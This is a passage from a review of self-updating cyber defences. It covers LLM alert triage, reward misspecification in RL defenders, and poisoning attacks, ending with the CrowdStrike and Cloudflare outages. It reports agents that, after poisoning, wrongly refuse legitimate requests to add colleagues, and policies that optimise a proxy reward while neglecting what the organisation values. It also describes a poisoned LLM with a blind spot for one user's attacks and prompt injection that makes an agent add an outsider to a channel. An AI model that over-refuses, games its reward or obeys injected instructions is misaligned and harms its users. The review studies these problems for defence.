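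As Chen and colleagues describe it, a skill that passes the final gate goes into use without anyone approving it. Operators can read and edit the text, however, which is an advantage over a neural network. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 100 papers on language-model agents for security and conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

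Reading the rules doesn't fully reveal the policy, however, because the language model has to interpret them. With no rules, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with analysts on 55% of past phishing alerts, and Kimi-K2.6 agreed on 73%. An organisation that replaced one model with the other could therefore change its triage decisions without editing the skill.

### Results on later alerts

Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four kinds of alert from one large company's SOC. For each kind, the software learned from 100 alerts and then triaged 150 that all came later. They ran each learning method, including GEPA and ACE, three times on the same alerts, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent.

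On the past alerts, REFINE was the only method to reach recall 1.0 in all four scenarios. The largest improvement was for NTLM-Hash, where accuracy rose from 0.217 without rules to 0.907.

The next table covers the later alerts. Each cell shows the average number of threats missed, followed by the share of harmless alerts dismissed. Both are calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Scenario (threats among 150 alerts) | No rules | GEPA | ACE | REFINE |
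| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails (66) | 1.5; 11% | 10.1; 63% | 10.4; 62% | 0; 34% |
| Host-Process: suspicious programs (60) | 13.6; 68% | 30.6; 89% | 25.2; 87% | 11.6; 76% |
| NTLM-Hash: credential theft (19) | 3.3; 51% | 9.7; 93% | 1.6; 80% | 0; 47% |
| PROC2_HEYE: contact with an attacker's server (5) | 0; 88% | 0.3; 99% | 0; 99% | 0; 98% |

REFINE missed the fewest threats, or tied for the fewest, in every scenario. In phishing, it also dismissed three times as many harmless alerts as the agent did without rules. For Host-Process, its recall fell from 1.0 to 0.807, so it dismissed almost one threat in five. The agent without rules had a recall of 0.773, so REFINE caught about two more threats out of 60. The rules from GEPA and ACE lowered recall to 0.49 and 0.58, roughly doubling the number of missed threats.

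For NTLM-Hash, accuracy with REFINE's rules fell from 0.907 on past alerts to 0.537 on later ones, slightly below the 0.547 of an agent without rules. Chen and colleagues traced the drop to new software. In the later period, 87.7% of the harmless alerts came from programs, such as new security tools, that had not appeared in the training period. The rules correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones. REFINE erred on the side of caution and still caught all 19 threats, but most of the expected saving in work disappeared.

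The comparison favours REFINE on recall because GEPA and ACE were optimising accuracy. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by applying REFINE's final gate to ACE's candidates. No phishing candidates passed, and the Host-Process candidates that did had a later recall of only 0.575, so the gate alone doesn't explain REFINE's lead. In another test, on past Host-Process alerts, removing either the first draft based on all alerts or the sampling that favours missed threats lowered recall to 0.933, and none of the three runs produced an acceptable skill.

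Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Kimi-K2.6 again gave a recall of 1.0 in all four scenarios, and NTLM-Hash accuracy reached 0.983. But these figures cover only past alerts, on which DeepSeek-V3.2 had also looked excellent. The researchers included as many threats as they could find. Real alert streams contain a much smaller share of threats, so the accuracy figures don't show how much work a SOC would save.

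### How much a perfect score proves

REFINE missed no later threats in three scenarios, but two of them contained few threats to miss. If a system misses a share m of all threats, the chance that it catches n independent threats in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

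| Scenario | Threats caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PROC2_HEYE | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| NTLM-Hash | 19 of 19 | 15% |
| Phishing | 66 of 66 | 4% |

A SOC would need to catch about 300 threats without a miss to bring the limit down to 1%. The three runs used the same alerts, so they don't provide three times the evidence. Alerts from a single attack also tend to resemble one another, so 19 alerts may amount to fewer than 19 independent tests.

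The same arithmetic applies to the gate. A skill that misses 20% of threats has about a one-in-six chance of catching all eight in the NTLM-Hash training set. The software also tries many drafts and selects one that passes, so a lucky pass is even more likely. For Host-Process, the gate used 40 threats. A perfect score on a fair, independent test of that size would have put the miss rate below about 7%, but the skill missed 19% of threats in later alerts. Either the search had fitted the rules too closely to the old threats, or the new ones were different.

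### When the analysts are wrong

All these figures measure agreement with analysts. The labels are the decisions analysts made in their daily work, and no one separately established which alerts were real attacks. If an analyst dismissed a real intrusion, REFINE counts it as harmless and rewards a skill for dismissing it too. The gate does not prevent this, because it guards only against missing threats that analysts recognised.

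Because recall must be exactly 1.0, every accepted skill has to escalate any harmless alert that an analyst escalated by mistake, and will probably escalate similar ones. When two similar alerts received different decisions, the revision instructions tell the language model to look for a detail that explains the difference and turn it into a rule. This works well if the analyst noticed something subtle, but if the analyst was just tired, the model may invent a reason and apply it to future alerts.

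Chen and colleagues regard inconsistent labels as differences in judgement between analysts, not as errors to remove. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the alerts or labels, and that the agent's tools return accurate information. An attacker might well try to break both assumptions.

Bad feedback can make a system less accurate than no feedback would. When Zhang and colleagues used ACE on a financial labelling task without giving it the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE had the answers.

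Analysts' decisions may not be independent of the software that raised the alert. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, the monitoring tool's own category for an alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly. It would rank a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless alert about 99.5% of the time. The category may be very accurate, but past verdicts may also have shaped it. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend an audit before large-scale use to check whether the categories vary with the analyst, the shift or the age of the rule.

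### Learning from analysts in a live SOC

A simpler system has much more evidence from practice. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes software that learned triage from analysts at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. AACT uses a standard supervised classifier, rather than RL or a language model, to predict whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation. If the probability is low enough, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it.

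Its most useful inputs are recent decisions on similar alerts. For each type of alert, it calculates

investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts resolved

over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for the customer concerned and across all customers. If analysts investigated 2 of the last 40 alerts of one type at a company, the rate is 5%. AACT calculates similar rates for the accounts and machines named in the alert, so a confirmed attack on one account raises the priority of the next alert about it.

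Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report that it wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation (its false-negative rate), or less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two of these cases, the same incident also produced other alerts that AACT passed on to analysts. In both exceptions, analysts had mislabelled earlier alerts.

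The 1.36% comes from a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but sent to analysts instead. The sample includes every type of alert, even rare ones, and supplies new training examples. Turcotte and colleagues don't retrain AACT on the alerts it closed, because it would then learn from its own verdicts as if they were an expert's. REFINE could have the same problem when it relearns from recent records, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether those records exclude the agent's own dismissals.

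These results are stronger evidence than REFINE's because they come from live use on far more alerts. But Turcotte and colleagues work with the system they evaluate, and they don't report the size of the sample behind the 1.36%. Analysts also judged the sampled alerts, so an attack they failed to recognise would not count as a miss.

AACT also changes its behaviour without anyone approving the change. Its stored classifier can stay the same for months, but the investigation rates update with analysts' new decisions within five minutes. If analysts wrongly close several alerts of one type, AACT may start closing the next ones automatically. Customers report most labelling mistakes in time for the next retraining, but not necessarily before they affect live decisions. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts made independently.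 Neither measure would help if the whole team mistook an attack for routine activity.

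## When the reward leaves out what the organisation needs

Even with accurate data, a defence can improve its score without meeting the organisation's needs, because the reward rarely covers all of them. For example, restoring a server removes an intruder but interrupts the service, while leaving it running maintains the service but lets the intruder stay. The penalties in the reward determine how training balances these harms, and training does not account for any harm that has no penalty.

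### Three goals that can conflict

Security specialists usually divide security into three goals. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, integrity means nobody can change it without permission, and availability means legitimate users can reach the services they need. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) use the example of a payroll system in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*. Employees log in through an authentication server, enter their hours through a web server and fetch payslips from a database server. An attacker who copies employee records breaches confidentiality, one who alters financial records breaches integrity, and one who takes the database offline, so that nobody can submit a time sheet, attacks availability.

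The same action can help one goal and harm another. If an intruder is copying records from the database on payday, restoring the server ends the theft but locks out the staff. Sometimes the defender can remove just the malicious program and keep the server running, but finding the program takes extra monitoring. A defender can't require both no intruders and no interruptions, whereas REFINE could make perfect recall a condition for anything else to count.

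Cadet and colleagues measure the damage from an attack with a "resilience drop":

drop = sum over goals of [ weight × sum over servers of (successful attacks × cost) ]

The organisation chooses the weights, which add up to 1, and the cost of an attack on each server. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure with equal costs. It links confidentiality to the authentication and database servers, integrity to the authentication and web servers, and availability to all three. The table shows how much one successful attack counts under these settings. The first two sets of weights come from Cadet and colleagues, and the third comes from Mujtaba and colleagues.

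| Server attacked | Equal weights | Availability 0.8, others 0.1 | Confidentiality 0.6, others 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Database | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Web | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

An online shop might prefer the second set, and a company with trade secrets might prefer the third. In one simulation by Cadet and colleagues, the attacker disrupted the web server 126 times despite a PPO defence. The same attack counted as more serious when availability was the top priority.

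### A reward that omits three servers

Mujtaba and colleagues at the US software company Kitware used a version of CAGE-2 with 16 machines, including these three servers. The reward kept the benchmark's usual penalties but left out the three servers, so the defender lost nothing when an attacker disrupted them. The researchers deliberately left them out of the reward so that they could measure the reward and the servers' protection separately.

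They trained a PPO policy on this reward and tested it for 200 steps at a time against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for the three servers. The policy earned the best reward of any defender, −588, compared with −3,199 for one that only watches. But the resilience drop was 0.61 for both, on a scale where 1 is the worst. Against attackers that knew the way to the three servers, the drop was 0.63 to 0.83 with the PPO policy and 0.65 to 0.85 with the defender that only watches.

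This result was almost inevitable, because protecting the three servers used up turns and earned no reward. It shows how much damage an omission from the reward can do, but not how often designers make one.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general problem with a model in which a person values several things, the software's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off. Suppose an organisation values four things equally, and the squares of their levels can't add up to more than 100. If each starts at 5, the total value is 20. Software that maximises only the first two will raise each of them to 7.07 and let the others fall to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the organisation's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

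Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this kind of optimisation converges, everything the goal leaves out falls to its lowest possible level. If that level is low enough, the person ends up worse off than at the start. In the Kitware test, the limited resource was the defender's one action per step.

Designers can also leave things out of a reward by accident. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained in a simulator without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic. A reward can penalise good work too. Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule-based defender in CAGE-4. By KEEP's own criterion, 65.2% of the rule's restorations were justified, compared with 45.6% of KEEP's, and the rule recovered more machines. It still scored 333 points lower than KEEP, almost entirely because of the benchmark's unlisted penalty for restoring machines.

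### Mixing two policies

The obvious remedy is to add the missing servers to the reward and train again, but that takes time, and priorities can change during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave the learned policy alone and mix it with a second one that favours the operator's goal:

π = (1 − α)π_RL + απ_align

Here π_RL is the learned policy, π_align is the second policy, and α is the second policy's share of the mix, between 0 and 1 (not a discount factor). To build the second policy, the software scores each action by its immediate benefit to the chosen goal, counting only the servers linked to that goal. The second policy gives the highest probabilities to the actions with scores closest to the best possible.

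Suppose the learned policy analyses the operational server with probability 0.8 and the second policy does so with probability 0.1. With α = 0.5, the combined probability is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the two policies restore the database server with probabilities 0.05 and 0.85, that action also ends up with probability 0.45. Mixing has the same effect as tossing a coin at each step to decide which policy to follow, so it doesn't produce a compromise between the two actions. A higher α makes the second policy more likely to be chosen.

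### Comparing the remedies

Mujtaba and colleagues compared a fixed α of 0.5 with three alternatives. In the first, they retrained the policy with a reward that included a bonus for each action that helped the chosen goal. In the second, they gave the operator's goal full weight by setting α to 1. In the third, the software set α to 1 whenever an attacker was disrupting one of the relevant servers, and to 0 otherwise.

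The table shows the results for confidentiality against the wandering attacker. Each figure averages five separately trained policies, with 100 episodes each.

| Defender | Alignment score | Reward | Resilience drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only watches | 0.00 | −3,199 | 0.61 |
| PPO, original reward | 0.00 | −588 | 0.61 |
| Fixed α of 0.5 | 0.53 | −991 | 0.29 |
| Full weight on the goal | 1.00 | −3,648 | 0.27 |
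| Changed reward | 0.90 | −723 | 0.27 |
| Automatic switching | 0.52 | −970 | 0.28 |

The alignment score is the share of steps at which the defender chose an action that serves the goal. It does not measure damage. The original policy scores 0 and the second policy scores 1, so a mixture of the two should score about α, whatever the attacker does. Mujtaba and colleagues summarise the comparison as 0.52 for switching and 0.51 for a fixed α of 0.5, but the fixed setting scores slightly higher in their detailed results for this attacker. The difference is too small to matter in either case. A score of 0.52 for switching means only that the second policy was in use for about half of the steps.

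All four remedies cut the resilience drop by more than half, and a score of 0.52 came with almost as much protection as a score of 1. Most of the remaining damage was probably to the web server, which isn't linked to confidentiality. When the researchers chose integrity as the goal instead, the database was the unprotected server and the drop was 0.51 to 0.57, about twice as large as with confidentiality. This fits the weights of 0.8 for the database and 0.4 for the web server.

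Putting full weight on the goal earned a lower reward than doing nothing. Penalties for restoring machines can explain at most 200 points of the 449-point gap, so the attacker probably did more damage elsewhere once driven away from the protected servers.

Changing the reward was the best remedy on this small network, with an average score of 0.91 across the three goals and the smallest loss of reward. But it stopped working on larger networks. The next table shows the results when availability was the goal. The largest network had 12 critical servers.

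| Machines | Score, changed reward | Resilience drop, changed reward | Resilience drop, switching | Reward, switching | Reward, only watching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −1,842 | −3,199 |
| 31 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −5,353 | −5,483 |
| 46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.08 | −11,206 | −8,343 |
| 61 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.08 | −17,074 | −9,248 |

Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that in larger networks the bonus became too rare or too weak to learn from. Switching avoids this because its second policy doesn't have to learn which servers matter. The score exaggerates the collapse for confidentiality on the largest network, where the retrained policy scored only 0.06 but its resilience drop was 0.35, not much worse than the 0.32 for switching.

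Mujtaba and colleagues call switching "balanced and practical". That seems fair for confidentiality and integrity, where its reward on the largest network was about −4,300 to −4,500. For availability, switching kept the critical servers running, but on the two largest networks it earned less reward than a defender that did nothing. That result would hardly be balanced for an organisation that also cared about its other machines.

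### Why switching reacts late

The switch responds only after an attacker has disrupted a critical server. If that happens at step 10, the defender sees it at step 11. Until then, the learned policy chooses the defender's actions, and it ignores the critical servers.

A lost step means a short outage when availability is at stake, but it can do much more harm to confidentiality, because restoring a server doesn't bring back stolen data. The resilience drop counts every step equally, so under equal weights a theft completed in one step adds no more to it than a one-step outage of the same server. The confidentiality results therefore probably understate the harm of losing data such as payroll records. A thief on a real network may also trigger no alert, in which case the switch would never turn on.

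Putting full weight on the goal doesn't solve this either, because the second policy scores each action only on its immediate effect. Against an attacker that headed straight for the confidentiality servers, this policy had a perfect alignment score, but resilience fell by 0.16. The retrained policy had an alignment score of 0.97, but resilience fell by only 0.01, perhaps because the policy had learned to block the attacker earlier.

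Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching at the first signs of an intrusion. That would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, each of which would draw the defender away from the rest of the network. At present, switching barely lowers the reward when an attacker leaves the critical servers alone. In that case, the confidentiality version earned −731, compared with −729 for the original policy and −2,964 for full weight on the goal.

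### Who sets α and the goals

Changing α revises the policy even though the neural network stays the same, so it needs sign-off as much as retraining does.

Earlier work on the same method shows how much control the setting gives. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used it on software that plays text-based adventure games. They could make the software less deceptive and violent, but it then scored fewer points. When they steered ethically trained software the other way, raising α brought deception and killing close to the level of software with no ethical training. In a security system, an intruder or a careless administrator with access to α and the list of goals could likewise undo protections built in during training.

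There is no single right value. In the Kitware tests, the reward began to fall steeply at a point between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the goal and the attacker. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence*, O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues (2024) object that a single weighted reward fixes the trade-off in advance and the end user cannot change it. They therefore used an enlarged CAGE-2 network to train 11 policies, each of which divided the weight differently between defence and users' access to services.

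With all the weight on defence, the defence score was −687 and the access score 2,360. Moving 60% of the weight to access doubled the access score to 4,817 and lowered the defence score to −1,159. Moving the rest raised the access score by only another 14% and lowered the defence score to −4,577. Most organisations would probably reject the second step, but whether to take the first depends on how much they need the services.

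O'Driscoll and colleagues also swapped policies halfway through an attack, and the defence's behaviour changed accordingly. They suggest that a higher-level controller could choose among the policies, using intelligence about likely attacks and information about users' needs. Mujtaba and colleagues similarly propose that software could learn to set α from what it observes.

A system that sets its own priorities still needs a measure of success. If the Kitware defender had chosen α to maximise its reward against the wandering attacker, it would have chosen 0, because every remedy lowered the reward. Maximising the alignment score instead would have led it to choose 1 and neglect the rest of the network. Neither the reward nor the alignment score measures how much the payroll records matter compared with the factory's operational server, so somebody has to make that judgement before the software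 can learn from it.

Software can also write the reward. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make a simulated defender more "proactive". The simulator's standard reward, which specialists wrote, deducted 20 points for placing a decoy, whereas the language model's version added 20 points, plus 2 more at every later step. For a proactive defender with limited resources, the model set a penalty of 5. Mukherjee and colleagues report that such rewards can produce effective defences, but their procedure makes expert review optional.

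Decoys are a means of protecting the network, but under the first of these rewards a policy could improve its score by placing them when nobody was attacking. An operator who asked for a "proactive" defender might not realise that the request had reversed the sign of a number in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how serious it can be to reward a means as if it were an end. In its main example, a reward gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage, and the policy with the highest average reward stays there instead of pursuing the real goal.

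### Goals nobody has stated

Mixing policies lets an organisation change its priorities at once, without retraining. But it works only for goals that someone has already turned into a list of servers and a way to score actions. If Mujtaba and colleagues had left the web server off their list too, the second policy would not have been rewarded for protecting it, and changing α would not have made it a priority.

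Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in their model a person can avoid the losses by revising the software's goal at regular intervals. But the person has to see the state of everything they value, including what the current goal leaves out. Hicks and colleagues similarly recommend that tests measure not only the reward but also which machines attackers reach, how often, and where the defender concentrates its actions. In the Kitware test, these measurements would have exposed the problem immediately, because the simulator recorded every attack on the three omitted servers. On a real network, a server that is missing from the organisation's inventory might also be missing from its monitoring.

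## Corrupted experience and faulty automatic updates

A self-updating defence also depends on the data it learns from and the system that distributes its updates. An attacker can corrupt the data so that the defence learns the wrong behaviour. Even without an attacker, a faulty update can reach every machine before anyone has checked it.

### Poisoning what a defence learns

Corrupting the data a system learns from is called poisoning, and researchers have studied it for two decades. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems as "causative", which influence the training data, or "exploratory", which probe a finished system. Either kind can aim to get intrusions past the defence or to cause so many false alarms that the defence becomes useless.

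An attacker can usually corrupt training data without breaking into the database that holds it. Anyone can add malware samples to public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that exist to attract attacks), and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that defenders often collect samples from both.

Spam filters were an early target. A filter that learns which words are typical of spam will start to reject ordinary mail if enough of the spam contains ordinary words. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving one particular email.

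Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and report departures from it. If a detector keeps updating this baseline, an intruder can shift it gradually. Suppose a detector raises an alert when a server sends out over 20% more data than in the previous week. Traffic that grows by 10% a week never triggers an alert, but after 25 weeks the server is sending out almost 11 times as much as at the start. Rubinstein and colleagues studied the poisoning of anomaly detectors in 2009.

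### A blind spot for one user

False labels can corrupt a model faster. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two small language models to classify alerts as malicious or harmless. They used 1,000 correctly labelled alerts, then added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. The table shows each model's accuracy on ordinary test alerts and the share of Alice's malicious alerts it dismissed.

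| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's alerts dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct labels | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Correct labels and 100 false ones | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

A security team that compared the poisoned model with the untrained one would see accuracy rise from 18% to 83% and might well adopt the poisoned model. Attacks through Alice's account would then go unnoticed.

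The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because 85% of the ordinary alerts were harmless, so software that dismissed every alert would score about 85%, slightly more than the poisoned models did. The untrained models seem to have done the opposite and labelled nearly every alert malicious, which would also explain why they never dismissed Alice's alerts. Reporting recall separately would have helped the team judge the models better, but if Alice was one of hundreds of users, dismissing all her malicious alerts would barely change the overall recall.

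Karlsen and Eilertsen used synthetic alerts that all had the same structure. In their scenario, the team adopts a poisoned model that someone else trained. A SOC that learns from its own analysts' decisions would face the same risk if someone could alter those decisions, but REFINE assumes that nobody can.

### Provoking a defence into blocking legitimate users

An attacker can also do harm by making a defence too strict. The best recent evidence comes from defences for language-model agents, which act for users in email, chat and other software. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SED. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent's actions were harmful. If it finds harm, SED writes a security rule to prevent a repeat and shows the rule to the agent in later tasks where it seems relevant. SED has no correct labels to learn from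 once it is in use, so it depends on the model's judgement.

SED works well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for these attacks, SED cut the attack success rate from 49% to 0.42% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks.

Noor and Jiang (2026) turned this learning process against its users in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. In a simulated Slack workplace, they hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, the judge correctly identified the harm, and SED wrote a rule. The rule should have forbidden membership changes requested in untrusted text, but SED often wrote a broader one that treated adding or inviting people as dangerous in itself.

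Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone. Afterwards it completed 18, and it refused at least one in each of the ten runs. Unrelated tasks were unaffected, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts. Testing only whether SED stopped attacks would therefore not have revealed the drop in completed requests.

The effect was milder in a second batch of ten runs, with 52% of legitimate requests completed instead of 36%. One attack caused the drop, and repeating it made no further difference. The completion rate recovered to about 60–65% during later harmless use, but the rule stayed in memory.

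The method works only if the first attack succeeds. Three newer models did not follow the hidden instruction, so SED had no harm to learn from. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, and all of them failed. In one, they planted fake reports of successful attacks in the agent's data, but the judge rejected them in all ten cases. The weakness was in how SED generalised from a real attack that it had correctly recognised.

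SED can also make this mistake without an attacker. The judge sometimes marked legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful, and SED could then write a rule against them. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happens.

A network defence could overgeneralise in the same way. For example, it might learn from one intrusion to block a supplier's whole address range. The attacker would then have caused an outage even if the intrusion itself had achieved nothing. An extreme case is McFadden and colleagues' example of a badly designed reward, under which a policy scores well by locking every account.

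False feedback seems to increase wrongful refusals more than successful attacks. *Membrane* (2026) describes a self-updating memory that helps a language model decide which requests to refuse. At a poisoning rate of 20%, feedback that labelled safe requests unsafe raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, or to 32.1% if the attacker knew the system's inner workings. Feedback that labelled harmful requests safe barely changed the attack success rate, which went from 2.1% to at most 2.5%.

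Wrongful refusals also rose when Membrane learned from uncorrupted experience. They increased in 11 of 12 tests in which it learned from a live stream containing an unfamiliar type of attack. In the worst case, they rose from 5.1% to 17.0%, although the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. Many organisations would accept that trade-off, but a defence that made it repeatedly could end up refusing a lot of legitimate work.

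### Tampering with rewards in meta-learning

With meta-learning, attackers can also target the starting policy from which the defence adapts. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022) analyses an attacker who has broken into the training system and can alter, within set limits, the rewards sent from the simulator to the learner. The attacker stops once training ends, but the damaged starting policy remains.

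MAML uses rewards both to adapt to each task (the inner loop) and to improve the shared starting point (the outer loop). An attacker can corrupt the outer loop simply by reversing the sign of every reward, which makes the learner search for the worst starting point instead of the best. The learner's records would show the score improving because they would contain the reversed rewards, so only a test that the attacker couldn't reach would reveal the problem.

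An attack on the inner loop is subtler. Multiplying each reward there by a number δ changes the update to

θᵢ′ = θ − ηδ∇Lᵢ(θ)

In ordinary RL, halving every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the same policy still earns the most. Halving rewards only during training does matter in MAML, because training finds a starting point suited to updates of a certain size, and updates after training will be twice that size.

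In the earlier example with a one-number policy and four past attacks, halving the rewards in the inner loop moves the starting point from 1 to about 2.14. The total loss after one update with uncorrupted rewards then almost triples, from 0.5 to 1.48.

Li and colleagues report that small manipulations badly damaged performance in their experiments, and that training against a simulation of such an attacker made the learner more robust. They studied meta-RL in general, not network defence. An attacker with this much access could probably do worse than adjust rewards, so the first precaution is to protect the training system.

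### Defences against poisoning and their limits

One defence is to trust some data more than the rest. *Membrane* gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight. Even with a poisoning rate of 20% and an attacker who knew the system, wrongful refusals returned to 10.8%, the same as without poisoning. But this worked because the system never retrieved the poisoned entries. Honest entries awaiting vetting have the same low weight, so the system would presumably learn little from them either. The speed and reliability of the defence would then depend on whoever does the vetting.

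Another precaution is to limit how much each update can change. The system that Ruan and colleagues built to revise the safeguards around AI agents looks for the smallest change that fixes the observed failures. This helps preserve what already works, but small changes add up. In the example of the server that sends out more data each week, a limit of 10% per update would not have stopped the drift, but a limit relative to a fixed reference would have. If the detector's baseline could rise no more than 50% above the level an engineer last checked, it would reach the limit in the fifth week. Legitimate growth would also reach the limit, so someone would then have to find out what had caused the rise.

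When a policy is written in words, a small edit can also change many decisions. "Refuse requests to add people when they come from untrusted text" and "refuse requests to add people" differ by only a few words, but the shorter rule blocks everyone's requests. Limiting how many decisions an update changes would be more useful than limiting how much text it changes.

Ruan and colleagues assume that attackers cannot modify the deployed safeguards. Attackers may be unable to do so directly, but they can still influence the next version by causing the failures that the system learns from.

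Separate validation data can catch some of this. Noor and Jiang added an automatic check that runs before SED saves a new rule:

1. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule covers.
2. The software checks whether the rule would block them, and whether it applies to an action such as inviting people without considering who asked.
3. If the rule is too broad, SED rewrites it, up to twice.
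4. The software accepts the new version if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If no version meets both conditions, it keeps the narrowest one that still detects the attack.

The check raised the share of legitimate requests completed from 52% to 88%. Showing SED a matching legitimate example while it wrote the rule raised the share to 82%. With a different agent, the example worked better than the check, raising the share from 44% to 72%, compared with 60% for the check. Neither method restored the original 100%, partly because agents sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the rule correctly allowed them, which testing only the rule's text would miss.

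Validation also tests only the cases that someone thought to include. The ordinary test alerts in Karlsen and Eilertsen's experiment could not reveal a blind spot for Alice, and a test set that the attacker can alter offers no protection.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Automatic security updates can do enormous damage with no attacker involved, as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the Cloudflare outage of 2025 showed. Neither outage involved RL.

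CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of the software in stages, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company did not stage its updates to "Rapid Response Content", which describes suspicious behaviour to look for.

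According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), detection engineers wrote these descriptions, and software checked and distributed the update. In February 2024, the company introduced a new template for describing attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied values for only 20. The tests and the first four releases accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it.

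On 19 July, one of two new descriptions required a particular value in the 21st field. The software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update because it checked the description against the template, which listed 21 fields, and not against what the machines supplied. CrowdStrike had relied on the validator, a stress test from March and the earlier successful releases, and had not tested the new descriptions in the software that would interpret them.

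CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that in that time it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. VentureBeat reports that airlines cancelled 5,078 flights, and TechTarget describes disruption at healthcare organisations and government agencies. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of Windows machines running Falcon were online again.

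CrowdStrike corrected the field count and made the software check that a value exists before reading it. The company now tests every new description and releases them in stages, pausing after each stage to look for problems. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and that customers can keep their machines on a chosen version of the content.

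### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. A machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests based on the score. The model uses a "feature file" that lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query generated this file every five minutes and that the company sent it to its whole network, so that the model could keep up with new bots. In this case, software created the update without a person approving each version.

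At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's access permissions. The query then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew. Cloudflare's traffic software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. When it received a file with more than 200, it crashed instead of rejecting the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, though going from 60 features to more than 200 would mean at least tripling.)

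The engineers were updating the database in parts, so at first some runs of the query produced good files and others bad ones. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence, which strengthened the suspicion. Visitors to customers' sites saw the first errors at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop new files from being produced until 14:24. They replaced the bad file with an older one, most traffic recovered by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

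ThousandEyes (2025) lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. Many customers could not log in to Cloudflare to change their settings, because the login page depended on a service that had failed.

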